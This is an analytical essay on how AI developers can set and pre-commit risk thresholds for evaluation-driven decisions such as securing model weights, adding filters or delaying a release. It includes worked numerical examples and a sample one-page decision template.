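Many industries set two limits on risk. Above the upper limit, the risk is unacceptable regardless of cost, and below the lower one, operators don't have to reduce it further. Between the two, they must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing so is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. This requires them to weigh each protection against its own cost, much as a separate threshold for each action would.

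American regulators used to limit the risk from each of three rocket launch hazards to 30 in a million, but replaced these limits with one of 100 in a million for all three together. A launch with a risk of 80 in a million from debris and 5 in a million from each of the other hazards would have failed the old rule but would pass the new one. This seems reasonable, since it doesn't much matter which hazard the risk comes from. But the old limits all applied to the same decision, whether to license the launch, so this precedent doesn't support using one threshold for every action. An AI developer could similarly set a combined limit for cyber and biological risk when deciding whether to release a model, but it would still need a different threshold for adding a filter.

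### How far risk estimation has come

When Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024, there was little research on estimating these risks. An April 2026 review by Ziosi and colleagues describes several new methods. In one, researchers divide representative attacks into steps, estimate how often each step succeeds without AI, use benchmark results to judge how much AI helps, and combine the steps into an overall estimate. They have done this for nine kinds of cyber risk.

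The review still describes the field as immature compared with nuclear or aviation safety. Researchers haven't settled how to combine evaluations, incident reports and data on how people use models. There is no relevant history for loss of control, the risk that people could no longer control an AI system. The review also warns that a single risk figure can hide uncertainty and look more precise than it is. Companies still rely on capability thresholds, which mostly reflect whether a harm is possible and often leave out how likely it is.

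The 2024 recommendation therefore still seems right, although cyber estimates probably deserve more weight now than they did then. Having a method doesn't show that its estimates are accurate, and severe attacks are too rare to test them well.

Ziosi and colleagues also doubt that cost-benefit analysis suits decisions that involve so much uncertainty and many harms nobody can quantify. They mention an alternative from climate planning, which tests each option against many possible futures. Developers could use it to look for thresholds that perform acceptably across the range of plausible costs, instead of the best threshold for a single guess at those costs.

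### Letting each user set a cut-off

One compromise is for the developer to publish test scores and error rates and let others choose their own cut-offs. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) suggests something similar for factories. Its model estimates the probability that a process falls short, and each user can decide whether to approve the process based on what the two errors would cost them. With test 1, a score of 45 means a 3% probability that the tested AI model has the capability. A company storing the weights could skip the extra security if its threshold for that is 5%, while a regulator with a 1% threshold for filters would still require a filter.

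This gives everyone a suitable threshold even if they disagree about costs. It also lets outsiders check whether the developer's decision was reasonable.

The easiest way to game this approach is to overstate the test's accuracy. Suppose the developer reports only whether the model tested positive, and claims a sensitivity of 95% when the true figure is 80%. At a base rate of 10%, a negative result would appear to leave a 0.6% probability that the model has the capability, when the true probability is 2.4%. Users with a 1% threshold would wrongly leave the filter off. Accurate error rates are also hard to obtain because few suitable control models exist. And publication doesn't stop the developer from waiting until it sees the score to decide how heavily to weigh each kind of error.

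### Fixing several thresholds and actions before testing

A developer can instead publish a list of cut-offs, each with its action, before it runs the test. This keeps most of the value of separate thresholds and leaves the developer less room to change its mind after seeing the results. Some companies already have a version of such a list. Ziosi and colleagues distinguish policies in which successive thresholds trigger specific safeguards from those with a single tripwire, such as "do not release".

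Once the cut-offs are fixed, the developer has a reason to influence the score. Suppose a model's true score is 56, the cut-off for a delay is 54, and repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of three points. A single run would score below the cut-off 25% of the time. If the developer ran the test five times and reported the lowest score, that score would be below the cut-off 77% of the time. The policy should fix the number of runs in advance and use their average. It should also specify how hard testers must try to bring out the model's abilities, since weak effort lowers every score.

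A developer can also break the commitment. Painter thinks developers are quite likely to feel pressure to cross their own limits because a rival has crossed them. The early proposals had an escape clause that let a developer continue if it believed that stopping would make the world more dangerous, but it had to notify the authorities and call for government intervention. Painter mainly wants companies to stop claiming that they manage the risk adequately when they no longer do. Requiring a public statement would at least make it embarrassing for a company to use the clause as a pretext.

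The main drawback of fixed cut-offs is that they go out of date when the base rate or the model changes. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) tested language models that predict whether an action will be hazardous. At a cut-off chosen for the original model, a retrained version wrongly rejected about 13% of the conditions it had trained on, compared with 1.7% for the original. It also did worse overall than a version retrained by another method, but choosing a new cut-off for each version removed that disadvantage. A policy can allow for this by fixing the procedure for calculating cut-offs, so that they can be updated without reopening the debate about how serious each kind of error is.

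A safety margin helps with errors that nobody can measure in advance. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for one to cover weak testing and later gains in capability, but Ziosi and colleagues report that companies often leave it out. Lowering the cut-off for a delay by three points would cost about $130,000 per model if the margin proved unnecessary, much less than the $2.3 million the test is worth for this decision.

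### One early warning, then separate decisions

The third compromise is a single threshold that triggers only closer study. Koessler and colleagues recommend using training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, for this. It predicts danger poorly but is easy to measure, so it can identify the models that need further scrutiny. They also suggest that crossing a risk threshold could require a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to test more thoroughly.

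Outsiders can easily check whether a model has crossed a single capability threshold. Using one threshold also means the developer doesn't have to argue about the cost of stopping training for a model whose capabilities never come close to justifying a stop.

The warning has to come early enough for the action with the lowest threshold. If the filter is one of the decisions, the warning must be set at 39 points, and 57% of models would need closer study. If every model gets the filter anyway, the warning can move up to 47 points, and 31% of models would need closer study. Making cheap protections standard therefore also reduces the number of models that need closer study.

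A warning at 47 points would still miss 8% of dangerous models, so the developer should also study a random sample of models that score below 47. A developer could game the warning by keeping the study from reaching a conclusion, or by setting the costs of errors after seeing the first results. The policy should give the study a deadline and specify what happens if nobody has decided by then.

These compromises work better together. A developer could use the early warning to decide which models to study, set widely spaced thresholds for the decisions that follow, and publish the scores so that outsiders can check both steps.

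### A one-page standard for a gate

A developer can write such commitments on one page for each gate before testing starts. Here are two pages side by side for the same model and test.

| Field | Extra security for the weights | Two-month delay of the release |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to add the security now | Whether to delay while staff add safeguards |
| Decider | Head of security | Chief executive, whom a board committee can overrule |
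| Default action | Add the security | Release on the planned date, after waiting up to two weeks for a late result |
| Cost range | Costs $1–4m and prevents $20–100m of harm if the capability is present. Action threshold 1–20%, best guess 5% | Costs $5–15m and prevents $30–200m of harm if the capability is present. Action threshold 2.5–50%, best guess 20% |
| Base rate | 10% | 10% |
| Cut-off | Leave the security off below 47 points | Delay above 54 points |
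| Required evidence | Average of five runs, and proof that the same procedure finds the capability in a model known to have it | Average of the same five runs, and a check that the test's answers were not in the training data |
| Retest date | In three months, or sooner if the model gets further training or new tools | At the end of any delay, and before releasing a new version |

The default is the action that would be best without a test. If the default is to release on time, the developer has a reason to let the test run late, so the page allows a wait of up to two weeks.

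Both pages must have the same base rate, since they concern the same capability in the same model. Outsiders can easily check this, and a developer that wrote 10% on one page and 3% on the other would have to explain why. The required evidence differs because each decision has a different harmful error. Leaving off the security is dangerous if the test missed the capability, so the developer needs a control model. To justify a delay, the developer needs to rule out leaked answers, because the delay is wasteful if the result is a false alarm.

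If the model scores 50, the probability of the capability is 9%, and the developer should secure the weights and release on time. Someone with different costs could disagree, because across the cost range the cut-off for securing the weights could be anywhere from 39 to 54 points, and the cut-off for delaying release anywhere from 44 to 61. If the score is below 39 or above 61, no costs within the range would change either decision.

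If a test counts harmful outputs instead of awarding points, the evidence field should also state the harm rate that the test must rule out. In an example from *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, the same cost ratio requires at least 915 trials with no harmful output to rule out a rate of 1%, and 92,097 to rule out 0.01%. If a page gave the cost ratio without the harm rate, the developer could choose the easier test.

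Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, propose a similar document, a "Context Brief" for organisations considering an AI tool, such as a rail company that wants help screening job applicants. It lists the decisions ahead, the main uncertainties and the evidence needed. It also distinguishes between what testers can learn from a model's outputs and what they can learn only by watching people use the model. The evidence field should make the same distinction, because no score on test 1 can show what attackers would manage in practice.

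*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the person making the decision, who would record its purpose, the consequences if it is wrong, and why these options were considered and not others. That person would also list the parts of the safety argument they don't understand and say whether the decision depends on them. Barrett and colleagues tried the method on two scenarios, one involving a fictional robotics company, but had not yet used its tests of understanding on anyone.

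They also warn that a safety document can look coherent because its writers left out awkward facts or found their reasons afterwards. The one-page standard has the same weakness, so the developer should complete every field before the test. Whenever the developer changes a figure, it should keep the old one visible and record the reason for the change and the name of the person who approved it.

### Evaluations that need no gate

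Many evaluations shouldn't have such a page. *From More to Better*, which argues that not every evaluation should decide a launch, recommends giving each one a clear role. A weakness in a coding agent should block a launch only if users would encounter it often enough and the consequences would be serious enough. But a rare, very damaging failure may justify blocking a launch even when the model is better on average.

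The evidence a test has to provide should depend on the decision it informs. A test for screening ideas only has to separate the promising ones from the rest, while a test for a launch has to show how large the benefits and harms would be. If every evaluation had to meet the launch standard and could block a launch, cheap exploratory tests would become slow and expensive, and staff might avoid looking for faults that could delay the product. But if some evaluations are exempt, a developer could relabel a launch test as research after a bad score, so it should decide which evaluations can block a launch before it runs them.
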